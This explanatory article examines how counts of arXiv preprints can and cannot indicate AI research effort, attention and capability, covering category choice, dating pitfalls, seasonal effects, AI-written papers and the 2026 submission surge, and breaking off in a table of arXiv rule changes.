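# arXiv preprint volume and topic trends as signals of AI research direction

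## What arXiv is and what a count of its papers could show

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free public server where researchers post papers, often before any journal or conference has reviewed them. A paper that goes up before review, or without it, is a preprint. The server holds more than three million articles in physics, mathematics, computer science and several smaller fields. Most papers on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data, appear there first. arXiv also publishes the date, authors, title, abstract and subject category of every paper, so anyone can count how many came out on a given subject in a given month. People who follow AI use such counts to judge where the research is heading.

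Paul Ginsparg, a particle theorist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, launched arXiv on 14 August 1991. Physics Today's *An archive of first resort* recounts that nuclear and particle physicists took it up quickly and other physicists followed. Particle physicists were already used to sharing manuscripts, having mailed each other paper copies for years. Ginsparg and the server moved to Cornell University in 2001, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and arXiv stayed there until it became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026. Monthly submissions reached a record 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

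Before a submission goes public, volunteer moderators who specialize in the subject check that it is research, would interest people in the field and is in the right category. They can move a paper to another category or decline it, and they may decline course projects, research proposals and news items, among other things. They do not peer review the paper. In a discussion that AIhub (2020) published, a computer-science moderator said that, as a working test, a paper has to make a scientific claim, present some evidence for it and cite other work. The same moderator said that companies and labs post many computer-science papers that they do not seem to have submitted anywhere else. A count of arXiv papers is therefore a count of papers that passed a fairly lenient check, and some of them will never be peer reviewed.

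### Why machine-learning researchers post before review

arXiv gained a computer-science repository in 1998, in partnership with the Association for Computing Machinery, but few computer scientists used it for about ten years. Researchers put papers on their own web pages instead. Sutton and Gong (2017) searched arXiv for the titles of papers from 63 selective computer-science conferences. They found about 1 percent of the 2007 papers and 23 percent of the 2017 papers. The 2017 figure was over 60 percent in machine learning and theoretical computer science, but close to zero in some other areas.

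The way computer science publishes explains much of this. Its main outlets are conferences, which typically accept 10 to 30 percent of submissions, and an author whose paper is rejected has to wait months for the next deadline. Even a good paper can be rejected several times. Posting a preprint lets other people read the work in the meantime. In January 2016 a quarrel broke out over whether to post papers still under review. The machine-learning researcher Cho, writing about the quarrel, cites Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook as one of the strongest advocates of posting. LeCun had written that many computer scientists thought selective conferences and double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, were slowing progress.

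The two main machine-learning conferences of the time also helped by allowing preprints. Imitation played some part too. Ginsparg said in Undark's *Why Preprints in Physics, But Not Biology?* (2016) that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) switched to preprints because a few leading practitioners promoted them and the rest quickly followed.

*Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people working in AI and human-computer interaction. Nine described posting to arXiv as the norm, thirteen mentioned visibility, and seven complained about how long peer review takes. Several worried that somebody else would publish their idea first, and one remembered two very similar papers that reached arXiv two days apart. Fifteen interviews, about half of them with students, can't establish how common each motive is. But the motives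 matter when counting papers. If people post early because their subject is crowded, the number of papers on a subject will grow faster than the amount of research as the subject becomes crowded.

Researchers in different areas of AI also post their papers at different stages. Sutton and Gong measured how many accepted papers were on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions. The share was 48 percent for the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. It was 9 percent for that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which required authors to declare any preprint when they submitted, although 46 percent of its papers eventually reached arXiv. So a paper on learning methods and a paper on language could be finished in the same week but enter the monthly count months apart.

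### Categories

arXiv files every paper under one subject class, called its primary category. Six classes cover most of what people mean by AI research. The descriptions below condense those in arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*.

| Category | Name | What belongs there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cs.LG | Machine Learning | All machine-learning research, including robustness, explanation and fairness; also applications of machine-learning methods |
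| cs.CL | Computation and Language | Natural-language processing, computational linguistics, speech, text retrieval |
| cs.CV | Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition | Image processing, pattern recognition, scene understanding |
| cs.RO | Robotics | Robotics |
| cs.AI | Artificial Intelligence | Expert systems, theorem proving, knowledge representation, planning, reasoning under uncertainty |
| stat.ML | Machine Learning (under statistics) | Machine-learning papers with a statistical or theoretical grounding |

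Counting only cs.AI papers misses most of the field. The official description of cs.AI excludes vision, robotics, machine learning, language and multiagent systems, because each has its own class. The classes cs.LG and stat.ML are also hard to separate, since their descriptions overlap almost entirely and differ mainly in emphasis. Some relevant work falls outside all six classes, for instance in cs.MA (multiagent systems), cs.NE (neural and evolutionary computing) or cs.SD (sound).

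A paper can also have cross-lists, which are additional categories where arXiv lists it. For example, a hypothetical paper about a robot that follows spoken instructions might have cs.RO as its primary category and cross-lists to cs.CL and cs.LG. A count by primary category includes it once, under robotics. A count of everything listed in each category includes it in all three, so adding those categories together counts it three times. Primary categories add up to the true total, while cross-lists show how much work from other categories touches a subject. Comparing a figure of one kind with a figure of the other is misleading. Moderators can also change a paper's primary category and add or remove cross-lists, so its categories reflect both the author's judgment and the moderators'.

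### From submission to announcement

To submit a paper, an author needs an account and, when new to a category, may need an endorsement from someone established in the field. The author then uploads the files, grants arXiv a permanent licence to distribute the paper and presses "Submit Article". Under the *Submission Guidelines*, the paper is date-stamped at that last step. Moderation follows and is usually quick.

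arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, with a cut-off at 14:00. A paper that arrives on Tuesday morning normally goes public on Tuesday evening. One that arrives on Friday after 14:00 waits until Monday, in a batch that covers three days. Daily counts are therefore lumpy for reasons that have nothing to do with research, and most analysts work with months.

A smaller problem affects monthly counts, because a paper's submission date and its identifier can fall in different months. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only when it announces the paper, and the first four digits give the year and month of the announcement. According to *Availability of submissions*, nobody can back-date an identifier. A paper submitted at 15:00 on Friday, 30 October 2026 would count as an October paper by submission date, but arXiv would announce it on Monday, 2 November,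 and its identifier would begin with 2611. The gap is longer if a moderator holds the paper. This hardly matters for a yearly total, but it can matter to somebody trying to establish the month in which a new method first appeared.

Revisions should not inflate a count of new papers much, because an author who corrects a paper is supposed to replace it, which adds a new version under the same identifier.

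### Effort, attention and capability

If the number of arXiv papers on a subject rises by half in a year, the rise might reflect more research effort, meaning more working hours, computing and money going into the subject. It might also reflect more attention, meaning more researchers choosing to write about the subject, whatever their results, or more capability, meaning AI systems can do more when tested. These three often rise together, but they don't have to. People easily confuse them in conversation, for example by concluding that robot hands are getting good because papers on them have doubled.

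In an invented example, 100 researchers write about robots that fold laundry in an ordinary year. Together they put in 60 person-years of work and post 50 papers, and the best robot can fold 40 of the 100 garments in a standard test. The four scenarios below for the next year each have 75 papers.

| What happens | Researchers writing | Person-years of work | Garments folded, of 100 | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
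| Ordinary year | 100 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Only effort rises | 100 | 90 | 40 | 75 |
| Only attention rises | 200 | 60 | 40 | 75 |
| Only capability rises | 100 | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| None of them rises | 100 | 60 | 40 | 75 |

In the effort year, the same 100 people drop their other projects and finish 50% more studies, though nothing they try works better than before. In the attention year, a video of a laundry-folding robot spreads, and 100 newcomers add a laundry experiment to papers they were already writing, while the original researchers move on to other work. Total work stays at 60 person-years, but less of it goes into each paper. In the capability year, a manufacturer releases a much better gripper. The researchers buy it, their experiments stop failing halfway through, and the same hours produce more papers. In the final year, they get software that drafts manuscripts faster. This is plausible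 because Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, names AI tools as one cause of the recent surge in submissions.

The last column alone does not distinguish these years, so other data are needed. The number of distinct authors would identify the attention year, and it is easy to check because arXiv's records contain author names. Data on hours, computing and budgets are mostly not public. Measuring capability requires testing the robots themselves. Paper counts cannot replace that test, because capability can rise even while the count stays flat or falls, for example if the firm with the best robot publishes nothing.

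Sutton and Gong raise a related difficulty. When submissions in an area grow, the count alone does not show whether the area has more researchers or the same researchers have begun posting papers they used to keep on their own web pages. They therefore started from conference programmes, where the total number of papers is known, and measured what fraction was on arXiv. In the laundry example, this change in posting habits would add a fifth kind of year, with more preprints but the same number of papers.

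### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort statistics by when they move relative to the business cycle. Building permits are a leading indicator because they tend to turn before the economy does. Industrial production is coincident because it turns at about the same time, and the average length of unemployment is lagging because it turns afterwards. The same terms work for paper counts. If x(t) is the number of papers on a subject in month t, and y(t) is the quantity of interest, we can compare x(t) with y(t + k) for various values of k. The count leads by k months if the two fit best at a positive k, is coincident if they fit best at zero, and lags if they fit best at a negative k. Two series that both climb year after year, as AI data often do, will fit fairly well at any k, so it is safer to compare their changes than their levels.

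Whether arXiv counts are a leading indicator depends on what they are compared with. They lead conference proceedings, but not uniformly. Of the 2017 conference papers that Sutton and Gong found on arXiv, 56 percent were posted before or during review and the rest only after acceptance. The counts lag research effort by roughly the length of a project, since the work comes before the paper. They follow researchers' attention most closely, though a researcher still settles on a subject some months before posting anything about it.

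It is unclear whether changes in paper counts come before or after changes in capability. A paper that introduces a method may come out a year or more before any system uses the method well. But many papers test, explain or adapt a system that a company has already released, so they can only follow the capability they study. Most subjects include both kinds of paper, in proportions that probably differ between, say, a new training technique and a popular commercial chatbot. Finding that papers lead capability in one subject is therefore weak evidence that they do in another.

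### What people want to know from the counts

A doctoral student choosing a thesis subject, or a foundation deciding what to fund, mostly wants to know which research directions are getting more attention. Paper counts are a reasonably good measure of this if one considers share as well as volume. Volume is the number of new papers in a period, and share is the number of papers on a topic divided by the number of all papers in the same set and period. If the number of papers on a topic doubles while the total for the field also doubles, the topic's share stays the same.

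Other people want early warning, so they ask how soon a new direction shows up in the counts. The delay can be long because an important method often has no settled name in its first months. A search for the name finds nothing until enough authors have agreed on one, and a rule that requires, say, 50 papers adds a further delay. A looser rule gives an earlier date but more false alarms.

Policy analysts and forecasters tend to ask the hardest question, which is whether growth in papers permits any conclusion about what AI systems can do. Answering it requires separate records of papers and test results, and a check on whether the two move together once the field's general growth is removed from both. A large number of papers on a subject is not, by itself, good evidence that systems have improved. One of the AI researchers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed said that the pace of the field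 now pushed people towards "low-hanging fruit", where they used to spend a year on one good problem. Such work can add many papers to a category for quite a while without making any system much better.

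## Counting AI papers by category and month

arXiv's own page on computer science in 2025, *Article statistics for 2025*, lists 136,823 articles plus 15,395 cross-lists from other fields. So the total for the year is either 136,823 or 152,218, depending on the counting rule. Anyone who makes such a count has to pick a source, a set of categories, a rule for cross-lists and a date, and then remove duplicates. Most of these choices are easy, but the wrong date field can make a slowly growing series appear to double.

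### Choosing a source

The quickest source is arXiv's statistics pages. Each gives the monthly number of articles and cross-lists in one archive, such as computer science, for one year. The figures take minutes to copy, and anyone can check them. *Monthly Submissions* has a downloadable series for all of arXiv that starts in August 1991, and *Submissions by Category since 2022* has interactive charts of individual categories. All of these contain only totals, so they can't be used to count papers about a particular subject.

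The official totals can also change years later. In 2026, *Article statistics for 2019* listed 3,219 computer-science articles for January 2019, but a copy from April 2024 listed only 3,036. The figures for February and March also rose by about 6 percent. The reason is unclear, but arXiv may have changed how it counts papers with two equivalent category names. Computer science grew by 24 percent between 2018 and 2019, so a 6 percent revision equals about a quarter of that growth. It is safest to download the figures for all years on the same day and record the date.

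Counting topics or authors requires a record for each paper. arXiv provides these records in bulk through OAI-PMH, a standard protocol that libraries use to share catalogue records, and updates them each night after new papers go up. Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, also has a copy. The main drawback is that, according to *Open Archives Initiative (OAI)*, users cannot request only the papers submitted in a certain month. They have to download the whole collection, or at least a whole category, and sort it by date.

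The third source is arXiv's search API, which lets programs send queries. A program can ask for all cs.CL papers from March 2023 and get the number of matches without downloading any of them. UA Libraries notes that the API needs no key and allows one request every three seconds. At that rate, a monthly series for six categories over 14 years takes 1,008 requests, or about 50 minutes. Retrieving the records is more awkward because the API returns at most 2,000 at a time and 30,000 per search.

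For a study of recent submissions (2026), Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent send about 1,100 counting queries to the API. The agent counted 39,267 papers for September 2026, while the official total was 40,363. Contaldi attributes such gaps to withdrawn and reclassified papers.

Maltzan (2026) told users in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* that arXiv could not raise its API rate limits for now and would probably introduce API keys later. In June, Maltzan's *Rate limit issue* (2026) described several days of slow responses and errors. A counting script should therefore retry failed requests, because recording them as zero papers would create a false dip in the series.

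The statistics pages are enough for plain totals by category. The bulk records are better for almost everything else, and the API is handy for checking a few numbers.

### Choosing categories and a rule for cross-lists

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted papers in seven categories: cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CV, cs.LG, cs.NE, cs.RO and stat.ML. arXiv's staff supplied the figures, mostly for 2015 to 2020. Using the same list lets others compare the results with a well-known report. A narrower question may need a shorter list, but anyone tracking language models through cs.CL alone will miss the many papers on them under cs.LG and cs.AI.

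Primary categories are the natural choice for totals. For example, *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), a study of a million arXiv papers, used only each paper's first category. Including cross-lists makes sense when the aim is to miss as few papers as possible, as in a topic search.

The two rules can give quite different results. Contaldi's counts, which include cross-lists, show 6,008 papers in cs.AI, 5,730 in cs.LG and 2,880 in cs.CL for September 2026. Many papers appear in two or all three of these categories, so their combined share of the 19,618 papers listed in computer science that month is smaller than the three quarters implied by adding the counts (14,618). cs.AI is slightly larger than cs.LG in these counts, but much smaller in the totals that *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) took from the Kaggle records, with 18,871 papers against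 72,867. The periods differ, but I expect most of the contrast comes from authors who add cs.AI as a second label.

Some published tables do not state which rule they follow. A rough test is to add up all the categories and compare the sum with the official total. A sum far above that total would mean that papers are counted several times. The 40 computer-science categories in the Kaggle totals add up to about 456,000, while arXiv had about 397,000 computer-science papers at the end of 2022. The study came out in January 2024, so papers added after 2022 could explain the difference, and the study probably counted each paper once.

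Mixing the rules also distorts growth figures. *Article statistics for 2022* has 70,084 articles and 11,907 cross-lists. Articles alone grew by 95 percent from 2022 to 2025, but comparing the 2022 articles with the 2025 articles plus cross-lists would give 117 percent.

### Choosing the date

An arXiv paper has a submission date for its first version and another for its latest version. Its identifier shows the month it was announced, and its bulk record has a datestamp for the record's last change. The first version's date is the best choice for most purposes, since it is closest to when the work was finished and later revisions do not affect it. The API labels this date "published", though it is unrelated to journal publication. In the bulk data, the date is in the version history, which the arXivRaw format includes. The datestamp is useless for counting papers by month because arXiv has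 updated large numbers of old records at once.

Monthly counts can depend heavily on whether papers are dated by their original submission or their most recent version. In early 2026, Woit searched arXiv's website to see whether AI-written papers were flooding hep-th, its category for theoretical high-energy physics (*Looks Like it is Happening…*, 2026). The results suggested that submissions had nearly doubled. A reader, Jerry Ling, pointed out that the searches had used the date of each paper's most recent version. Woit repeated them with the original dates and posted both sets of numbers.

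| Period | By latest version | Change | By original submission | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December, 2024 to 2025 | 780 to 1,192 | +53% | 815 to 855 | +5% |
| 1 January to 1 February, 2025 to 2026 | 659 to 1,137 | +73% | 544 to 617 | +13% |
| 1 to 15 February, 2025 to 2026 | 333 to 581 | +74% | 276 to 311 | +13% |

Chang (2026) reached the same conclusion using an AI coding agent in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*. The agent reproduced Woit's first numbers almost exactly, but when it reran the searches by original submission date, the doubling largely disappeared.

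Counting papers by the date of their latest version inflates recent months, because a revision moves a paper from its original month to a later one. Suppose that authors post 100 papers every month and revise 20 of them exactly six months later. An older month loses 20 papers to a later month and gains 20 from an earlier one, so it still shows 100. The six most recent months have gained 20 papers each but have not yet lost any, so they each show 120. The series appears to jump by 20 percent even though the number of new papers per month is constant. In a count made a year later, the jump would appear a year later in the series.

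The corrected figures still show a rise of 13 percent in January and early February, which suggests a real increase but doesn't establish one. If papers arrive independently, two counts of about 544 and 617 typically differ by about 34 through chance, and these differ by 73.

### The delay before announcement

Counting by identifier instead of submission date makes little difference in most AI categories. In July 2026, an author whose own preprint was on hold at arXiv compared the submission and announcement dates of 63,847 papers. arXiv's records do not include announcement dates, so the author took them from saved copies of announcement pages, at roughly three-month intervals from 2015, and from arXiv's pages for the latest 90 days. The median delay was one working day in cs.AI, cs.CL, cs.CV, cs.LG, cs.RO and stat.ML, and about nine in ten papers in each category were announced within two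 working days. The delays had not risen for any sustained period since 2015.

A month has about 21 working days, so a delay of one day moves about 5 percent of a month's papers into the next month. A similar number arrive from the month before, so the month's total changes little.

Papers on AI policy and ethics are a partial exception, because many of them go to cs.CY (computers and society). The median time from submission to announcement there was two working days, but a tenth of the papers took 21 or more, so the submission and announcement months of a cs.CY paper can easily differ.

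### Removing duplicates

An analyst with full records can remove duplicates by merging the downloads from all the chosen categories, stripping the version number from each identifier, and keeping one record per identifier. An analyst with only API counts has no records to merge, but a single query for papers in "cs.LG OR stat.ML" counts a paper listed in both categories once.

A few categories have two names. Numerical analysis is both math.NA and cs.NA, systems and control is both eess.SY and cs.SY, and information theory is both cs.IT and math.IT. Since March 2025 the bulk data have included such papers under both names, so anyone who downloads both archives gets them twice. The API indexes them only under the first name, so an API search for all of computer science misses most numerical-analysis papers. The double naming hardly affects cs.LG or cs.CL, but it can explain why two counts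 of the whole archive disagree.

The current month should also come out of the series, since it is incomplete.

### Growth from 2011 to 2025

arXiv's statistics pages give a consistent series for computer science as a whole. The table uses *Article statistics for 2011*, *Article statistics for 2013* and *Article statistics for 2018*, together with the pages for 2019, 2022 and 2025.

| Year | Articles | Cross-lists | Growth in articles per year since the row above |
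| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 7,886 | 1,912 | |
| 2013 | 13,659 | 2,422 | 32% |
| 2018 | 38,163 | 5,799 | 23% |
| 2019 | 47,408 | 8,598 | 24% |
| 2022 | 70,084 | 11,907 | 14% |
| 2025 | 136,823 | 15,395 | 25% |

The number of articles grew about 17-fold in 14 years. Some of the early growth came from computer scientists who were just starting to use arXiv. Growth was slower after 2019, a period that includes the pandemic, and total arXiv submissions rose by only about 2 percent in 2021.

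In the Kaggle totals, the AI categories cs.CV, cs.LG, cs.CL and cs.AI together make up 47 percent of all computer-science papers. Contaldi estimates that from January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers grew by 24 percent a year in computer science overall, 18 percent in cs.LG, 44 percent in cs.CL and 47 percent in cs.AI. These estimates are adjusted for the time of year and include cross-lists.

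I find it surprising that cs.LG, the main machine-learning category, grew more slowly than computer science as a whole. Authors may have begun to label similar work cs.AI or cs.CL instead, but these counts are not enough to confirm that. Growth in cs.CL has also slowed below its average. From January to September 2025, it had only 21 percent more papers than in the same months of 2024.

### Doubling times and the time of year

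People often express growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a constant rate of growth. If a count rises from N1 to N2 over t years and doubles every T years, then N2 = N1 × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N2/N1).

Computer science had 4,635 articles in January 2022 and 8,432 in January 2025. The ratio is 1.82 and its natural logarithm is 0.598, so the doubling time is T = 3 × 0.693 / 0.598, or about 3.5 years. Other start and end months give very different answers.

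| Start | End | Years between | Articles | Doubling time in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2022 | January 2025 | 3 | 4,635 to 8,432 | 3.5 |
| January 2022 | October 2025 | 3.75 | 4,635 to 13,732 | 2.4 |
| October 2022 | January 2025 | 2.25 | 7,339 to 8,432 | 11.2 |
| October 2022 | October 2025 | 3 | 7,339 to 13,732 | 3.3 |
| All of 2022 | All of 2025 | 3 | 70,084 to 136,823 | 3.1 |

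January had the fewest papers and October the most in both 2022 and 2025. Measuring from a January to an October therefore exaggerates growth, and measuring from an October to a January nearly hides it.

The time of year accounts for most of the gap between the 3.5-year and 2.4-year doubling times, based on an estimate from the 2022 counts. The October 2022 count was 58 percent above the January 2022 count. Nine months of growth at 25 percent a year would explain a rise of 18 percent, which leaves a seasonal factor of about 1.34. Dividing the October 2025 count by 1.34 gives about 10,250 articles, and the doubling time since January 2022 becomes 3.3 years.

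Comparing the same month across years still gives noisy growth estimates. Between 2022 and 2025, doubling times range from 2.6 years for September to 3.7 years for November. Full-year totals or running 12-month totals are more reliable than any single pair of months.

Conference deadlines are a likely cause of the peaks. NeurIPS and ICLR, two large machine-learning conferences, usually have their deadlines in mid-May and late September, respectively. In 2025 the three busiest months for computer science were October, May and September. The ICML deadline falls around the end of January, and February 2025 had 27 percent more articles than January. October's count may also be higher because NeurIPS announces its decisions in September and some authors post only after acceptance.

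The older data fit this explanation too. In 2013, when far fewer machine-learning researchers used arXiv, May was one of the quietest months in computer science. In 2019 it was the busiest, by a single paper. But deadlines can't be the whole explanation. Holidays and university terms also affect when people finish papers, and Contaldi found distinct monthly patterns in fields that don't depend on these conferences.

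The number of weekdays in a month, which varies from 20 to 23, also affects monthly paper counts. Contaldi estimated that, for arXiv as a whole since 2010, months with 10 percent more weekdays have almost 9 percent more papers. The estimate for computer science since 2022 is about 2 percent, so an analyst who counts only AI papers can probably ignore the effect.

For an annual growth rate g, the formula for doubling time becomes T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Contaldi's rates give doubling times of 3.2 years for computer science, 4.3 for cs.LG, 1.9 for cs.CL and 1.8 for cs.AI. But cs.CL would take 3.6 years to double at its 2025 growth rate of 21 percent.

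## Separating growth in research from growth in posting

arXiv had almost twice as many computer-science articles in 2025 as in 2022, but computer scientists did not necessarily do twice as much research. There may have been more of them, each may have written more papers, or they may have posted papers that would once have stayed off arXiv. The yearly count N is the product of these three things:

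N = R × P × f

R is the number of active researchers. P is the number of finished papers divided by R, so a paper with five authors counts once. f is the fraction of finished papers that reach arXiv, which depends on authors, who decide whether to post, and on moderators, who turn some papers away.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to give each factor a share of the growth:

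ln(N2/N1) = ln(R2/R1) + ln(P2/P1) + ln(f2/f1)

In this invented example, the number of posted papers in a field triples.

| Factor | Start | End | Ratio | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Papers per researcher | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Fraction posted | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 43% |
| Papers on arXiv | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 | 100% |

Researchers in this field wrote 2,000 papers at the start of the period and 3,750 at the end, so their output less than doubled. Some of that rise may come from splitting the same work into more papers.

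No public source gives all three factors for AI, so an analyst has to combine several sources. The best data are on f, at least up to 2017.

### How many papers reach arXiv

Sutton and Gong studied 63 conferences to measure f for the most selective part of computer science. They searched for 82,427 conference papers from the bibliographic database DBLP among 177,129 arXiv papers in computer science and statistics. They accepted a match if the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least one word. This rule found 7,313 papers. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and a second check suggested that the rule missed about 6 percent of the conference papers that were on arXiv.

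The share of the conferences' papers found on arXiv grew at least 23-fold between 2007 and 2017, to 23 percent. The conferences can't have grown nearly that fast. Even if they had tripled in size, adoption of arXiv would account for about three quarters of the growth in their arXiv papers on a logarithmic scale. Early counts of computer-science papers on arXiv therefore mostly reflect researchers starting to post there. In language processing and computer vision, the share started rising sharply around 2014, so counts of arXiv papers in those fields from the mid-2010s exaggerate how fast the research grew.

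An older paper, *Earlier Web Usage Statistics as Predictors of Later Citation Impact*, assumed that the number of articles written each year was roughly stable, and so attributed all of arXiv's growth to better coverage (f). That assumption may have been reasonable for physics at the time, but it would be a poor one for AI now.

Adoption can raise the counts only until f, the share of papers posted to arXiv, reaches 100 percent. Starting from 23 percent in 2017, it could multiply the count by at most 4.3. Computer-science articles grew 3.6-fold from 2018 to 2025, so adoption could still explain much of the growth in computer science as a whole.

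Machine learning had much less room to grow through increased posting. In 2017, 65 percent of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning were already on arXiv, so posting the rest would have increased the count by a factor of only about 1.5. Contaldi's estimate of 18 percent annual growth implies that cs.LG grew about 1.9-fold between January 2022 and November 2025 alone. More researchers or more papers per researcher must explain some of that growth.

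These limits apply only to papers that top conferences accepted. Sutton and Gong had no data on rejected papers, and papers from weaker venues may have started from a much lower fraction. About a third of the conferences had not yet listed their 2017 papers. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since, so any value of f for the 2020s is a guess.

### AI-assisted writing and papers per researcher

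The recent argument is mostly about P. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, save researchers time on writing, which may let them finish more papers.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated the size of this effect. They collected 1.2 million arXiv preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, and preprints from bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To build a detector, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the rewrites and the originals. They treated authors as having adopted a language model in the month of their first abstract to score above a set threshold on the detector. They then compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after that month.

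Adoption of LLM writing tools was associated with a 36.2 percent rise in output on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN. On arXiv, the rise was 43.0 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference is consistent with the idea that the tools help most when people write in a second language.

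Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot prove that the tools caused the rise. Researchers with a busy year ahead may be more likely to try a writing tool. The adoption date is also a problem, because the detector can only flag people who post, and someone who posts six papers has six chances to cross the threshold. The detector also works only on abstracts, can't tell which co-author used the tool, and misses heavily edited text.

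A bigger gap for AI is that the team left out the core AI fields, so that the boom in AI research would not distort the results. The 36 percent figure therefore covers physicists, mathematicians and other arXiv authors outside AI, who were using the tools of 2023 and early 2024. The effect could well be larger for AI researchers using the tools of 2026.

The extra papers may also contain less research. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no signs of AI writing, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference. According to Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, arXiv has also complained of seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more "salami papers" (one study sliced into several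 articles), and more dense papers written by AI. Slicing raises P without adding research.

At the extreme, a paper may have no research behind it. 闻乐 (2026), who writes for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the researcher Raphael Wimmer used the AI tool Prism to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that never took place.

### How many papers are AI-written

In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) estimated how much of arXiv was written by language models. To test arXiv's reason for restricting review papers, they made separate estimates for reviews (including surveys and position papers) and for all other papers. They used a language model to sort papers into the two groups based on their titles and abstracts.

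The table shows estimates for computer science from two detectors of AI-written text. Alpha estimates the AI-written share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives in them. Pangram, a commercial product, classifies each text separately.

| Type of paper | Detector | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | Alpha, corrected | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews | Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | Alpha, corrected | 6.2% | 18.9% |
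| Other papers | Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Earlier evaluations found error rates below 2.4 percent for Alpha and below 1 percent for Pangram. Elazar and Antoniak tested both on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write one. Pangram flagged none of them, but Alpha estimated that 1.9 percent of ordinary papers and 13.1 percent of reviews were AI-written.

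The Alpha figures were corrected with a standard formula from epidemiology. If a detector flags a share A of all papers, wrongly flags a fraction q of human papers and catches a fraction s of AI-written ones, the true AI-written share is (A − q)/(s − q). For example, if a detector flags 30 percent of reviews, wrongly flags 13.1 percent of the human ones and catches every AI-written one, the true share is about 19 percent. The correction assumes that q has stayed the same since 2022, which nobody can check.

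Even after the correction, the detectors' estimates for the 2025 reviews differ by 15 percentage points. This gap is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the published error rates.

Most of these estimates also use only titles and abstracts. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer-science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged the full text of 58 percent. Many authors seem to use a language model for the abstract and write much of the paper themselves. The detectors can't distinguish a paper that a model invented from one that it polished for somebody writing in a second language.

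Elazar and Antoniak estimated that about 31,600 of the 153,000 computer-science papers in 2025, or roughly a fifth, were AI-written. (Their total is close to arXiv's figure for articles plus cross-lists.) If none of the AI-written papers would otherwise exist, a rough calculation suggests that without AI the number of articles would have grown by about 16 percent a year since 2022, rather than the actual 25 percent. The same calculation with the full-text result gives about 20 percent a year.

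The true effect could be outside this range. Many flagged papers would have appeared anyway, while AI tools may have sped up the coding or analysis for papers with human-written abstracts. Still, AI-written text alone probably doesn't explain most of the growth up to 2025.

### The surge of 2026

Growth since then has been much faster. Boboris gave submission counts for three Septembers in an arXiv blog post announcing new limits. Comparing the same month in each year avoids seasonal swings.

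| Month | Submissions, all of arXiv | Growth per year since the row above | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% | 7.6 years |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% | 2.1 years |

The next month set another record, with 42,152 submissions.

Reports disagree about where the growth was fastest. Gault writes that submissions "have sextupled in the computer science category". 闻乐 and Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limits, both say that only cs.AI grew sixfold and that other categories roughly doubled.

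The sixfold figure must refer to cs.AI rather than to all of computer science. Even if every arXiv paper in September 2026 was in computer science, sixfold growth since September 2024 would mean starting from at most 6,727 papers a month. But computer science already had 7,339 in October 2022.

cs.AI is too small to explain the surge. Contaldi's count for September 2026 has 6,008 papers there, cross-lists included. Even if all of them were new since 2024, they would make up only 30 percent of the 19,794 additional papers across arXiv. Some of the rise in cs.AI may also be relabelling.

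Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author, at arXiv and at other open repositories. This suggests that P has risen, but the 36 percent estimate can't account for the whole surge. Submissions grew by a factor of 1.96 from September 2024 to September 2026. If the older trend of 10 percent a year had continued (a factor of 1.20) and every author had gone from no AI use to the full 36 percent gain, submissions would have grown by a factor of 1.64, which leaves a factor of 1.2 unexplained. The real gap is larger, because many authors were already using these tools in 2024. Either newer tools must raise output by more than the older ones did, or many more people must be posting, and we can't tell which from the monthly totals.

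Avasthi points out that submissions doubled between 2016 and 2024, before anyone worried about AI agents writing papers, and calls that growth "the preprint model working". That is a fair reading of the earlier period, but wider use of preprints seems unlikely to explain a sudden quadrupling of the growth rate, particularly in fields that adopted arXiv decades ago.

### Changes to arXiv's rules

arXiv has responded with a series of rules, each of which may cause a series break, meaning a jump or drop that does not come from research.

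| Date | Rule | Likely effect on counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Each person may have three active submissions at a time | Small delays for prolific submitters |
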